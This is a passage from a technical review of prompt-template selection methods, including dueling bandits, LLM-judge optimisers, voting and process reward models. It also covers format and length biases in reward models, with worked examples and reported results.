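In two further experiments, the hidden score was an image's similarity to a target image in the first and the output of a reward model built on GPT-2 in the second. The second experiment selected answers instead of templates. For a question about what to do in Atlantic City, the score rose from 82 to 180 in 20 rounds, as the chosen answer changed from a short paragraph to a long numbered list. It is unknown whether people would have liked the list twice as much, and reward models can favour length and formatting even when they don't improve an answer.

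In *Neural Dueling Bandits*, Verma, Dai and colleagues (2024) extend the method by giving the network the query as well as the option, so the choice can change from query to query. They prove a bound on the error in the difference between two predicted scores, the only thing comparisons can determine, but their experiments use only synthetic data. *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026) also looks for the best option in each context, and reports that it requires significantly fewer comparisons when they are chosen adaptively than when they are spread evenly.

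*Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) covers users who reply late or never. If 80% of replies arrive in time, the method counts each recorded win for the first template as 1.25 wins and each missing reply as a loss, which gives the right number of wins on average. On 29 tasks with 500 templates each, this did better than leaving out missing replies. It is unclear why, because in the paper's model a reply is equally likely to go missing whichever template won, so leaving out missing replies loses data but doesn't introduce a bias. The preferences were again simulated from accuracy.

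### When no template beats all the others

APOHF gives every template a single score, which assumes that the templates can be put in order. Preferences need not allow this. Suppose a judge ranks the answers from three templates consistently on every question, but the ranking depends on the kind of question:

| Share of questions | Judge's ranking |
|---|---|
| 45% | A, then B, then C |
| 35% | C, then A, then B |
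| 20% | B, then C, then A |

Suppose template A beats B on 80% of questions, B beats C on 65%, and C beats A on 55%. A *Condorcet winner* is a template that beats every other one on more than half of the questions, and here there is none. A template's *Copeland score* is the number of opponents it beats on more than half of the questions, and the template with the highest score is the *Copeland winner*. Here all three templates tie with a score of 1. Breaking the tie by average win rate, which is 62.5% for A, 45% for C and 42.5% for B, makes A the winner, although C beats A on most questions. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair would also rank A first, and would wrongly predict that A beats C.

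The cycle exists only because one template has to be used for every question. Selecting a template for each query could give the judge its first choice every time, by using A, C or B depending on the kind of question.

A judge can also contradict itself on a single question. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had models compare answers from three other models to the same instruction. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were inconsistent for 4 to 8% of instructions, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's for 21 to 23%. GPT-4-Turbo was inconsistent most often when all three models were close in quality, as templates for the same task model often are. After averaging over all instructions, Xu and colleagues found no cycles (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A) among 20 models when the judge saw each pair in both orders, and rare cycles when it saw each pair in one random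 order.

### The Prompt Duel Optimizer

In *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer*, Wu, Verma and colleagues (2025) replace the user with an LLM judge and look for the Copeland winner. Their method, PDO, keeps a table of how often each template has beaten each of the others, and does not embed the templates or fit a network. It picks pairs by Double Thompson Sampling, which draws plausible win rates at random and chooses as if they were the true rates. If A has beaten B on 7 questions out of 10, the draws for A's win rate come from a Beta(8, 4) distribution, with a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.13. After 70 wins out of 100, the standard deviation falls to 0.05.

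Each round has four steps:

1. For every pair, compute a confidence interval for the win rate. Keep the templates that could still beat the most opponents if the top of each interval were correct.
2. For each template kept, draw a random win rate against every opponent. Pick the template with the most draws of at least 0.5.
3. Ignore the opponents that this template has clearly beaten. For each of the others, draw a new random win rate against it, and pick the opponent with the highest draw.
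4. Have the judge compare the two templates' answers on a batch of questions, in random order, and add the results to the table.

The confidence intervals are so wide that at round 10, a template compared with another on 25 questions would have to win at least 21 to count as clearly better. In a run of 30 rounds, the choice of templates therefore depends heavily on the random draws.

Wu and colleagues start with 20 templates for multiple-choice tasks and 50 for open questions. After rounds 10 and 20, they replace the ten weakest templates with ten variations on the best ones. *PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) instead uses the judge's comments to rewrite the losing template.

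On multiple-choice questions, the judge does one of two things. If the two answers differ, it decides which is correct. If they are the same, it decides which reasoning is better. Llama-3.3-70B wrote the templates, answered the questions and judged the answers for 16 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. Without any labels, PDO had the highest accuracy of five methods on 13 tasks. Wu and colleagues also used labelled questions to pick the most accurate template from the same candidates, which shows how much the judge missed:

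| | Average of 14 tasks | Web of Lies (who is telling the truth) | Geometric (identifying shapes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No template | 75.8% | 76.6% | 43.4% |
| Template picked by the judge | 80.1% | 94.2% | 59.8% |
| Template picked with labels | 82.4% | 97.9% | 71.2% |

The averages exclude date understanding and tracking seven objects. The judge achieved about two-thirds of the gain available with labels. Almost three-quarters of its gain came from Web of Lies, Geometric and tracking five objects. On two of the 14 tasks, the template it chose did worse than no template. Wording accounted for only part of the improvement on Web of Lies. One template with 100% accuracy contained two solved puzzles, while a template with 85.2% accuracy had only instructions.

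The closest competitor that doesn't need labels is *Self-Supervised Prompt Optimization* (2025), or SPO, which repeatedly revises a template and keeps the revision if a judge prefers its outputs. PDO beat SPO on most tasks, but at the settings that Wu and colleagues used for multiple-choice tasks, PDO makes 750 judge calls per run and SPO makes only 60.

For open questions, Wu and colleagues used four types of search query from MS MARCO. An LLM compared each final answer with a reference answer and marked it from 1 to 5. The sampling rule and random pairs got the same number of judge calls, so this test isolates the rule's effect. After 15 rounds, templates found with the rule scored 0.04 to 0.13 points higher than those found with random pairs. Choosing by comparisons also gave better templates than choosing by individual marks in seven of eight tests.

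Since Llama had both guided the search and marked the results, Wu and colleagues had four other models mark the answers that PDO and SPO templates produced for one query type. PDO led by 0.18 points when Llama marked the answers and by 0.09 to 0.20 when the other models did, so its lead does not depend on Llama's scoring alone. Ten volunteers also compared answers to 20 questions on which Llama had scored the two methods differently, and they agreed with Llama 87% of the time on average.

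### Criteria chosen for each query

Singla, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Rewarding with Prompt Optimization Enables Tuning-free Self-Alignment of Language Models*, search for a system prompt using an LLM judge's marks instead of comparisons. Their method, DRPO, first asks GPT-4 Turbo which qualities matter for a particular query. It picks two to five from a list of 14, including factuality, empathy and admitting limitations, or proposes new ones. It then marks the answer from 1 to 5 on each. If $C_x$ is the set of criteria for query $x$ and $m_c(y_p)$ is the mark on criterion $c$ for the answer under system prompt $p$, the score is

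$$s(x,p) = \frac{1}{|C_x|}\sum_{c \in C_x} m_c(y_p)$$

If a model without internet access invents an answer to a question about today's news, the judge might choose clarity, factuality and admitting limitations as its criteria and give marks of 5, 2 and 1, which average 2.7. The same answer might get a high score if the judge chose clarity, depth and engagement instead.

The search starts from a basic system prompt. At each step, GPT-4 Turbo reads the marks and comments for one query and writes three revisions of each current prompt. The two best prompts go on to the next step. Twenty steps produce up to 120 prompts. All the prompts in a step are tested on the same query with the same criteria, so their scores are comparable, but each score depends on a single answer. The search produces one system prompt for all queries, even though the criteria change from query to query. Singla and colleagues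 also use this kind of score to improve a set of worked examples, and they add to each new query the two examples most similar to it.

They tested the result on 800 questions, with GPT-4 Turbo marking helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement. These are average marks out of 5:

| | Mistral 7B Instruct | GPT-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Basic system prompt, no examples | 3.66 | 4.14 |
| Optimised system prompt only | 3.67 | 4.34 |
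| Optimised examples only | 4.04 | 4.42 |
| Both | 4.06 | 4.55 |

For Mistral, nearly all of the gain comes from the worked examples. The optimised system prompt adds only 0.01 without them and 0.02 with them, compared with 0.20 and 0.13 for GPT-3.5-turbo. When the search for Mistral's system prompt used a fixed list of criteria instead of choosing them for each query, the score fell from 4.06 to 4.02, slightly below the 4.04 for the basic prompt with the same examples. Differences this small are weak evidence that choosing criteria for each query improves the system prompt. Using the fixed list for the examples as well lowered the score to 3.86, so the choice of criteria may matter more for the examples.

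The full method raised GPT-3.5-turbo's marks by 1.03 for engagement and 0.77 for depth, but by only 0.12 for factuality.

### Preference and accuracy

The three methods measure different things, and only PDO's experiments could have found a disagreement between a judge's preferences and the right answers:

| | Source of the preference | What it measures | Check against accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
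| APOHF | Simulated user | Accuracy on 20 questions, plus noise | None independent of the preference |
| PDO | Llama-3.3-70B | Which answer seems correct, or which reasoning seems better | Answer keys for 16 tasks |
| DRPO | GPT-4 Turbo | Average mark on criteria chosen for the query | None |

APOHF's main experiment tests how quickly the algorithm finds an accurate template when preferences follow accuracy. It does not test whether real preferences follow accuracy. DRPO's final scores come from another version of the model that guided the search, so a bias shared by both versions would look like an improvement.

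For PDO, the template picked by the judge was on average 2.3 percentage points less accurate than the one picked with labels. The largest gap was 11.4 points, on Geometric. That gap is uncertain because it is based on an accuracy of 59.8% for the judge's choice, while a separate test in the same paper gives 67.2%, with no explanation for the difference. The higher figure would reduce the gap to 4 points.

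Wu and colleagues traced the problem on Geometric to the judge's difficulty recognising correct answers. When two templates gave different answers, Llama picked the correct one 59% of the time, compared with 89% on tracking seven objects and 85% on Web of Lies. They also ranked 20 templates by true accuracy and tracked the rank of the leading template in each round. With a perfect judge, the best template was leading by round 4. With Llama as the judge, the leading template's true rank reached about second on the other two tasks but stayed between sixth and eighth on Geometric.

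A judge with 59% accuracy needs many comparisons to show which template is better. Suppose template A is right on 70% of questions and B on 60%, independently. Then only A is right on 28% of questions, and only B on 12%. When both or neither are right, the judge picks at random. If it always picks the right answer when there is only one, it picks A 58% of the time. If it does so 59% of the time, it picks A only 51.4% of the time. A judge with accuracy $q$ multiplies A's lead by $2q-1$, so it needs about $1/(2q-1)^2$ times as many comparisons as a perfect judge to reach the same certainty. This is 31 times as many at 59% accuracy and 1.6 times as many at 89%.

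A stronger judge can therefore be worth a much higher price per call. Claude 4.5 Sonnet picked the correct answer 87% of the time on Geometric, which lowers the factor to 1.8. With Claude as the judge, PDO found more accurate templates than SPO on this task, reversing the earlier result.

Extra comparisons help only if the judge's mistakes are random. If the judge consistently prefers a certain style, extra comparisons make the wrong template's lead more certain. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that PDO may favour templates whose style suits the judge. The risk seems greatest when both answers are the same and the judge compares only the reasoning, since a template can then win without being more accurate. They tried counting such a result as 0.7 of a win for the preferred template and 0.3 for the other, instead of 1 and 0. On tasks where these judgements were noisy, this often led to more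 accurate templates.

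## Whether selection makes reasoning more reliable

Reasoning can be reliable in three senses: the answers are usually right, the model gives the same answer on every attempt, or rewording the template doesn't change the answer. Choosing templates by reward model score can improve accuracy without making answers more consistent across attempts or rewordings.

### Accuracy, agreement and stability

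Models that answer more consistently are often more accurate, though a model can also repeat the same mistake on every attempt. When Ku asked each law-school test question five times, GPT-5 gave five identical answers on 92.8% of the questions, and its first answers were 97.3% accurate. DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B, a small model trained to imitate a much larger one, gave five identical answers on 35.3% and was 58.7% accurate.

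Repeating a question under one template cannot show how the answers would change under another wording. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), language models chose genes from the results of a laboratory experiment. Their choices were highly stable across repeated runs of each prompt but differed between two prompts with similar meanings. Part of that difference may be reasonable, because the prompts differed slightly in emphasis.

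Most selection experiments measure accuracy. Sun and colleagues averaged single answers over many questions, as did Do and colleagues in their main test of per-query selection. Gerych and colleagues chose templates by agreement but judged the result by accuracy. None of these results shows whether per-query selection is stable when a user rephrases a question. The scorer may choose a different template for the new wording, so a small change in the question can cause a larger change in the task model's prompt. A developer could measure this by running the whole system, including the scorer, on paraphrases of each question.

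### How a vote can reverse the ranking

In majority voting, the task model answers several times and the most common final answer wins. Mahmud, Nakamura and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Aware Prompt Optimization for Aligning Black-Box Large Language Models*, give an example in which voting reverses the ranking of two templates. Template 1 succeeds on 40% of attempts at one question and 90% at another. Template 2 succeeds on 62% of attempts at both. If each question has only one possible wrong answer and ties go either way at random, the average accuracies are:

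| | One answer | Vote of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Template 1 | 65% | 63% |
| Template 2 | 62% | 77% |
| Half the answers from each template | 64% | 75% |
| The better template for each question | 76% | 89% |

Voting pushes success rates away from 50%. With ten votes, Template 1 falls from 40% to 27% on the hard question and rises from 90% to almost 100% on the easy one, so it loses more than it gains. Template 2 rises from 62% to 77%. Template 2 is ahead with only three votes, by 67.7% to 66.2%.

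A scorer trained on single-answer success would choose Template 1, which is less reliable for a system that votes, and so would a rule that picks the template whose answers agree most often. Two answers under Template 1 agree 67% of the time, compared with 53% under Template 2, partly because Template 1 often produces the same wrong answer.

The reversal in this example comes from averaging over questions, so it affects fixed selection. For a single question with two possible answers, the template with the higher success rate is also better under voting. With more possible answers, even per-query selection can go wrong. Suppose one template gives the right answer 45% of the time and the same wrong answer 55% of the time. Another is right 40% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over six wrong answers. The first is better for a single answer, but a large vote is almost always wrong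 with the first and right with the second. A developer who plans to use ten votes should train the scorer on whether the result of ten votes was right, though this takes ten times as many calls for each label.

### Choosing the template and the number of answers together

Mahmud and colleagues treat each combination of a template and a number of answers, up to 32, as a separate option. They had 25 templates for MATH, which makes 800 options. The user sets weights for quality and cost, and the search looks for the best option for each set of weights. It uses elimination by rounds:

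1. Divide the budget of trial answers equally among the rounds. With 800 options, there are ten rounds.
2. Run each surviving template on randomly drawn questions, collecting as many answers per question as its largest surviving option needs.
3. Reuse those answers for the smaller options. A set of 32 gives two votes of 16, four votes of eight, or 32 single answers.
4. For each set of weights, drop the worse half of the options.

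The early rounds rest on little evidence. With 20,000 trial answers in total, each round gets 2,000. In the first round, one question takes 800 answers (25 templates with 32 answers each), so each template is tested on only two questions before half the options are dropped. With 5,000 answers in total, the first round cannot cover even one question. For small budgets, Mahmud and colleagues add a screening step that uses a fifth of the answers on single attempts and keeps only the best few templates.

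They tested the method on six tasks:

| Task | Templates | How the final answer is chosen | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 25 | Vote | Correct answer |
| CommonsenseQA | 48 | Vote | Correct answer |
| Synthetic right/wrong task | 32 | Vote | Simulated correctness |
| Helpful and harmless replies | 20 | Highest score | Public reward models |
| Summarisation | 20 | Highest score | Public reward models |
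| Synthetic graded task | 32 | Highest score | Simulated scores |

For the four real tasks, Llama-3.3-70B gave 128 answers to each question under each template, and the experiments sampled from these answers. Each result is an average over 200 runs, with a fifth of the questions held out for testing. Choosing the template and the number of answers together beat choosing the template alone on all six tasks, by up to 50%. It also beat choosing the template on single answers and then tuning the number of answers, by up to 25%. These percentages compare rewards that include a penalty for cost, so they don't translate into points of accuracy. The two-stage approach was competitive only on CommonsenseQA and did especially badly on summarisation.

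The reversal also appears in real data. Among three hand-written templates tested on 300 MATH problems, the one that was most accurate with a single answer lost its lead as the number of votes grew.

Only MATH and CommonsenseQA test reasoning against true answers. On the two real tasks without an answer key, the same reward models pick the final answer and score the result, so an answer they overrate counts as a success. The method also uses the same template and number of answers for every question, however easy or hard.

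*Streamlined Reflective Evolution for Task-Adaptive Self-Refinement Pipelines* (2026) describes a related method, C-Evolve, which looks for groups of prompts that perform well by majority vote and evaluates each prompt by its contribution to that vote.

### Spending the same calls on more answers

In the two-template example, a scorer that always picks the better template for each question gets 76% of questions right with one call, almost as many as Template 2 gets with ten. A scorer that picks the better template 80% of the time gets 71%. If the templates hardly differ on any question, even a perfect scorer gains almost nothing, but sampling extra answers may still help.

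For strong models, voting may not help much either. In Ku's test, a vote of five raised GPT-5's accuracy from 97.3% to 99.0%, fixing 18 of its 28 mistakes and adding none. These corrections don't fit Ku's description of such errors as deterministic. Most of the gain may come from an unlucky first attempt, since GPT-5 scored 98.8% in Ku's separate test of single answers. For Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, the vote's accuracy was within 0.1 points of the separate single-answer result. Voting raised the small DeepSeek model's accuracy by 3.9 points, correcting 98 answers and spoiling 58.

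Ku also compared voting with an answer scorer, using the same five answers from the small model. The scorer was a process reward model, which rated the reasoning behind each answer, not the answer itself. Ku trained it on reasoning about 209 older questions, graded against the official explanations. Each piece of reasoning earned a point for every answer choice it judged correctly and another for giving the right reason. On 77 new questions, the results were:

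| Method | Accuracy | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 51.9% | 40 |
| Vote of five | 55.8% | 43 |
| Best of five by process reward model | 63.6% | 49 |

The reward model picked the right answer on nine questions that the vote got wrong, and usually only one or two of the five attempts had reached that answer. The vote was right on three questions that the reward model missed. A split at least this uneven would occur about 15% of the time by chance, so the advantage over voting is promising but uncertain. The comparison also leaves out the compute needed to run the reward model.

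Relying on an answer scorer's mistakes can waste extra calls. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with BetaPRM, a process reward model that also estimates how uncertain its scores are. The training data has 16 model-written continuations for each partial solution. If 12 reached the right answer, a standard process reward model would learn a target of 0.75. But if the true chance of success is 0.75, the share of correct continuations has a standard deviation of 0.11, so another 16 continuations could easily give a different target.

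BetaPRM instead predicts a range of plausible success rates, described by a Beta distribution with mean $\mu$ and concentration $\kappa$. Training makes the observed count of successes as probable as possible. The model's uncertainty about a step is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\kappa+1}}$$

A step with a mean of 0.80 has an uncertainty $\sigma$ of 0.20 if $\kappa = 3$, and 0.04 if $\kappa = 99$. If the selection rule subtracts $\sigma$ from the mean, the uncertain step scores 0.60 and the more certain one scores 0.76. The uncertain step would then rank below a well-supported step with a slightly lower mean.

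Li and colleagues had several versions of the scorer choose from the same 16 answers to each problem in four sets of visual maths problems. BetaPRM's choices were 1.3 to 3.4 points more accurate on average than those of a standard process reward model, depending on the underlying model. The gain is the combined effect of the new training method and a selection rule that penalises uncertain steps. The comparison included only reward models, so it does not show how well a vote among the 16 answers would do.

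The uncertainty estimates can also reduce the number of calls. One procedure generates answers in batches and stops when the leading answer's pessimistic score is higher than every other answer's optimistic score. Otherwise, it goes back to a doubtful step in a competing answer and continues from there. The procedure used up to 33.6% fewer tokens than always generating 16 answers, with higher accuracy.

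A template scorer could learn uncertainty in the same way from repeated answers under each template, such as the ten per prompt that Chen and colleagues collected.

### Writing prompts from correct answers

Several recent systems write new prompts instead of choosing from a fixed pool, and train on true correctness instead of a learned score. TRPrompt, by Nica and colleagues, trains on written critiques, which combine a model's judgement with the answer key, and uses no numerical reward model. A language model writes each critique after reading a prompt, the answer that prompt produced and the correct answer. A second model, the prompt writer, learns to produce the prompt when given the question and the critique. A search on validation questions then looks for the critique that leads to the best new prompts, and the prompt writer receives that critique with each new question.

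With Llama-3-8B in all three roles, the results on maths problems were:

| | GSM8K | GSMHard | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed step-by-step template | 85.6% | 28.0% | 39.4% |
| Prompt-OIRL, choosing among six templates | 84.5% | 28.6% | 21.3% |
| QPO, starting from 500 prompts | 86.1% | 30.8% | 37.3% |
| TRPrompt | 84.5% | 31.8% | 41.4% |

TRPrompt gained 3.8 points, or about 12 questions, over the fixed template on GSMHard, and 2.0 points on MATH. It makes an extra call for every question, and some of its early prompts contained parts of the calculation. When Nica and colleagues trained the prompt writer on GSM8K and tested it on MATH, it scored 37.2%, lower than the fixed template.

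Prompt-OIRL's original six templates include almost the same step-by-step sentence as the fixed template. If Nica and colleagues used those six, its scorer did 18 points worse on MATH than it would have by always choosing one of its own candidates. Differences in how they extracted the answers could also explain part of the gap.

In *Naive Prompt Optimization*, Chang and Chen (2026) have a teacher model repeatedly revise a single prompt using feedback from the task model's attempts, without a separately trained template scorer. They compare this with *GEPA*, an optimiser that also revises prompts from feedback but keeps several candidates with different strengths. The simpler method performed as well or better with fewer trial runs, and its advantage grew with stronger teachers. In interactive games, it was broadly competitive with GEPA, while training the model's weights worked better on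 some tasks.

In Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar (2026), in *RLPE*, the reward is measured accuracy. A 9-billion-parameter model reads ten of the task model's attempts, each marked right or wrong, and writes one prompt for the whole task. The task model then answers the same ten questions with the new prompt, and a program checks the answers. The share of correct answers is the reward. Singhal and colleagues trained a separate prompt writer for each of three benchmarks, with gpt-oss-20b as the task model:

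| Prompt written by | Enigmata (puzzles) | BIG-Bench Extra Hard | PlanBench (planning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline prompt | 34.8% | 15.3% | 5.2% |
| The 9B model before training | 40.3% | 19.7% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.8% | 23.0% | 43.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.4% | 22.2% | 58.1% |
| The 9B model after training | 51.6% | 27.5% | 46.6% |

These are large gains for a fixed prompt, and the trained model's prompts also helped larger task models and models from other families. But gpt-oss-20b ran at its lowest reasoning setting, and Singhal and colleagues chose benchmarks on which a higher setting greatly improves accuracy. Some of the gain may come from prompts that make the model reason more, and a developer could also make it reason more by raising the setting.

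They also removed training questions that good prompts answered correctly no more often than bad prompts did. On some benchmarks, this cut the training data by up to half. They did not filter the test questions, so the reported gains are averages over all kinds of question.

A final selection step can improve accuracy even when the reward is true correctness. *PRL*, which also trains a prompt writer this way, tests many of its prompts on validation questions and keeps the best. Without that step, average accuracy on seven classification tasks fell from 82.1% to 79.5%.

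### How much wording still matters

For models that reason before answering, common prompting techniques make little difference on average. *ReasonLab* (Preet, Lin and Patel, 2026) compared seven techniques with a direct question on ten multiple-choice datasets. On eight model configurations without built-in reasoning, accuracy with the direct question was 48.3%. Five techniques that ask for reasoning, including a step-by-step instruction and an expert role, raised this by 3.9 to 4.7 points, with no significant differences among the five. On four configurations with reasoning switched on, no technique differed from the direct question by more than 0.51 points. Switching reasoning on added 12.7 points for GPT-5.4 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.

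Some models also reason without being asked, so the benefit of a step-by-step template depends on what it is compared with. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) distinguishes asking a model for a direct answer from forcing it to give one. Choosing models by their gains over forced answers, then valuing them by their gains over requested ones, lost 7.9 points per chosen model in one case and 3.4 in another. A template scorer could make a similar error if it was trained on data in which the model was kept from reasoning as it normally would.

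Small average effects limit fixed selection, but they can hide large differences on individual questions, as in the GPT-4o experiment by Meincke and colleagues. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, separate such differences from luck. Suppose $K$ system prompts have true success rates $r_1, \dots, r_K$ on one question, with mean $\bar r$, and the model answers $M$ times under each. The expected variance of the measured success rates is

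$$\underbrace{\frac{K-1}{K^2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{r_i(1-r_i)}{M}}_{\text{luck}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(r_i-\bar r)^2}_{\text{real differences}}$$

If 16 prompts have true success rates near 50%, with a standard deviation of 3 points between prompts, each prompt needs about 260 answers before chance adds no more to the spread in measured rates than the real differences do.

Gao and colleagues measured how much Qwen3-4B's scores varied because of real differences between prompts and how much because of luck, using 16 prompts and 128 answers per question under each. The real differences were larger than luck on IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions about its output, but smaller on competition problems from the 2024 AIME. Training a model to write prompts on all 30 AIME problems brought no improvement, but training it on a single problem often did,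 especially if scores on that problem differed greatly between prompts.

The average over many problems hides these differences because different problems favour different prompts. If a prompt's effects on different problems were unrelated, averaging over more problems would shrink the real differences between prompts and the differences due to luck at the same rate. On AIME, the real differences shrank faster, which implies that prompts that helped on some problems tended to hurt on others. On IFBench, the two shrank at about the same rate. If the same prompts helped across questions, as Gao and colleagues take this to suggest, the real differences would have shrunk more slowly than those due to luck.

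On AIME, choosing a prompt for each query could therefore gain more than choosing one prompt for all queries, but a scorer would have to learn from very noisy labels. Gao and colleagues instead train on only the two problems where the prompts differ most. The resulting fixed prompt also improved results on other reasoning benchmarks and with a larger model.

Optimised wording can still help a reasoning model meet a test's requirements. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) used GEPA to raise a DeepSeek reasoning model's score on MATH-500 from 85.2% to 90.8%, while the average response time fell from 66 to 46 seconds. The new prompt specified conventions such as exact values instead of decimals, so part of the gain came from answers that were already nearly right. The result comes from one optimisation run, and another run might not find an equally good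 prompt.

The best wording can also depend on the model. In *Beyond the Answer* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 86.1% on one scientific reasoning test with a simple hand-written prompt and 100% with a prompt optimised by GEPA. On another test, the scores were 91.7% and 94.4%. All four scores are multiples of 1/36, so the gains were probably five questions on the first test and one on the second. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better on both tests with hand-written step-by-step prompts than with the prompts optimised on DeepSeek. A developer who changes the task model would need to test the chosen template again, even if the questions stayed the same.

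## Tests of what reward models prefer

Benchmarks for reward models usually measure how often the better of two answers to the same prompt gets the higher score. This is a good test for best-of-$n$, where all the candidates answer one prompt. It does not test whether a score of 3 means the same thing for two different prompts or whether bold text alone can raise a score, though both can affect a choice among templates.

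### Comparing scores across prompts

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski studied how to select training data, not templates. In their setting, a developer has a large pool of answers to many different prompts and keeps the 30% with the highest scores. Their protocol, Poolwise, measures the average human rating of the answers kept.

The main test used 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Each prompt had four answers. Six open reward models picked answers with average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random choice and 3.73 for a perfect one.

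They then subtracted a baseline from each score, the average score of twelve other answers to the same prompt. This lowered the average rating of the kept answers for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points, and for two closed judges, by 0.10 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 0.22 for Claude Haiku 5.5. The ratings fell even though subtracting a baseline seems a sensible way to remove the arbitrary constant that Bradley–Terry training leaves in each prompt's scores, and can't change the ranking of the answers to any one prompt.

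The ratings fell because some prompts had better answers than others. Differences between prompts made up about a quarter of the variance in the human ratings. The raw scores reflected some of these differences, and the subtraction removed them along with the arbitrary constant. For the model with the largest drop, half of the kept answers changed. The answers that were replaced had an average rating of 3.31, and their replacements averaged 2.65.

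Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also trained their own reward models to predict the ratings. If $r_j$ is the score of answer $j$, $h_j$ is its rating and $e_j = r_j - h_j$ is the error, the average squared error over the $n$ answers to a prompt is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j e_j^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j (e_j - \bar e)^2 + (\bar r - \bar h)^2$$

The sum on the right penalises errors in the differences between a prompt's answers, and $(\bar r - \bar h)^2$ penalises an error in the prompt's mean. They trained one model on this loss, one with $\bar h$ taken from a different prompt, and one without the term for the mean. With 1.7 billion parameters and 1,123 test prompts, the averages over five training runs were:

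| Mean ratings used in training | Pairs ranked correctly within a prompt | Average rating of kept answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 75.3% | 3.345 |
| From other prompts | 74.7% | 3.234 |
| None | 76.1% | 3.226 |

The model trained without means was the best at ranking answers to the same prompt, but it selected the worst set across prompts. It was trained only on differences between answers to the same prompt, and that training didn't teach it to give higher scores to prompts whose answers were better overall.

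This matters for choosing a template only if the developer compares scores across prompts. If an answer scorer receives every candidate answer with the same bare question, the model trained without means would be slightly better. Averaging each template's scores over the same questions is also safe, because a shift in one question's scores affects all templates equally.

A fixed cut-off is riskier. A developer might use one to send a question to a stronger model when no template's answer scores high enough. For five of the six open models, a cut-off that kept 30% of the answers on one half of HelpSteer kept 26 to 35% on the other half, but 46 to 60% on HelpSteer2, a later dataset.

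Rewording a prompt had a much smaller effect. Across three paraphrases of each prompt, the same answer's score had a standard deviation about 0.1 to 0.2 times the standard deviation of all the scores. Changing the whole template could shift the scores more.

### A bias towards one format

Wang, Shi and colleagues found in *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that a reward model can favour one kind of text even when the prompt asks for another. They use "template" to mean the typical format of an answer, such as a poem or a technical article, not the text placed before a question.

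As with scores under different templates, the problem arises because the training pairs may never compare one format with another, such as an article with an advertisement. Wang and colleagues write the learned score of a typical answer $\bar y$ to prompt $x$ as

$$r(x,\bar y) = r'(x,\bar y) + C(x,\bar y)$$

where $r'$ is the unbiased score and $C$ is the prompt-template bias. Because $C$ depends partly on the format, an answer in a favoured format can keep its bonus when the prompt asked for something else.

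One reward model was trained on requests for 20 kinds of text. When a prompt asked for an advertising phrase about healthy eating, the model scored a technical article higher (−3.01) than an advertisement (−3.15).

To estimate $C$, they add a small output layer that reads the model's internal state at the end of the prompt, before the answer begins. Training adds the term

$$(r(x,y^+) - C)^2 + (r(x,y^-) - C)^2$$

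to the usual loss, where $y^+$ is the preferred answer and $y^-$ is the rejected one. This pulls $C$ towards the average of the two scores. They then subtract $C$ from every score. In the advertising example, the advertisement now won, by −4.19 to −5.76. The subtraction itself cannot explain this, because the estimate of $C$ comes from the prompt alone and is the same for both texts. Retraining with the extra term must have changed the ranking.

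Using the corrected scores instead of the original ones in reinforcement learning raised a small Llama model's result on DROP, a reading comprehension test, from 29.5 to 31.6, but lowered its average mark on MT-Bench, a conversation test, from 3.09 to 2.98. The reward model's accuracy on ordinary chat pairs fell from 89.7% to 74.0%. A version that also corrects for length kept this accuracy at 88.2% and raised the MT-Bench mark to 3.67.

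If a pool includes a template that asks for a technical report, this bias could make that template win on questions where a report is of no use. Subtracting a separate $C$ for each template would remove real differences in accuracy along with the bias. If right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, a template with 90% accuracy averages 0.9 and one with 60% accuracy averages 0.6, but an exact subtraction would bring both averages to zero. Training pairs that compare different formats for the same request would address the cause of the bias.

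### Length, lists and other surface features

A reward model's scores on ordinary answers are poor evidence of whether it favours length or formatting, because a long, well-organised answer may also be a better one. Researchers therefore build pairs of answers that differ in one feature and as little else as possible.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, took answers with a certain feature and removed only that feature, making 200 pairs for each. A scorer that ignores the feature should choose each version about half the time. The version with the feature won this often:

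| Scorer | Bold text | List | Emoji | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 87.3% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 27.0% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 64.5% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 62.0% |

OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX trained further to remove several other biases. That training weakened the model's preference for bold text but strengthened its preference for lists.

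A small amount of data can make a reward model prefer bold text. Zhang and colleagues removed the training pairs that contained bold text, then added a few in which the bold version was preferred. When the added pairs made up 0.7% of the data, the reward model's preference for bold text rose from 57.5% to 88%.

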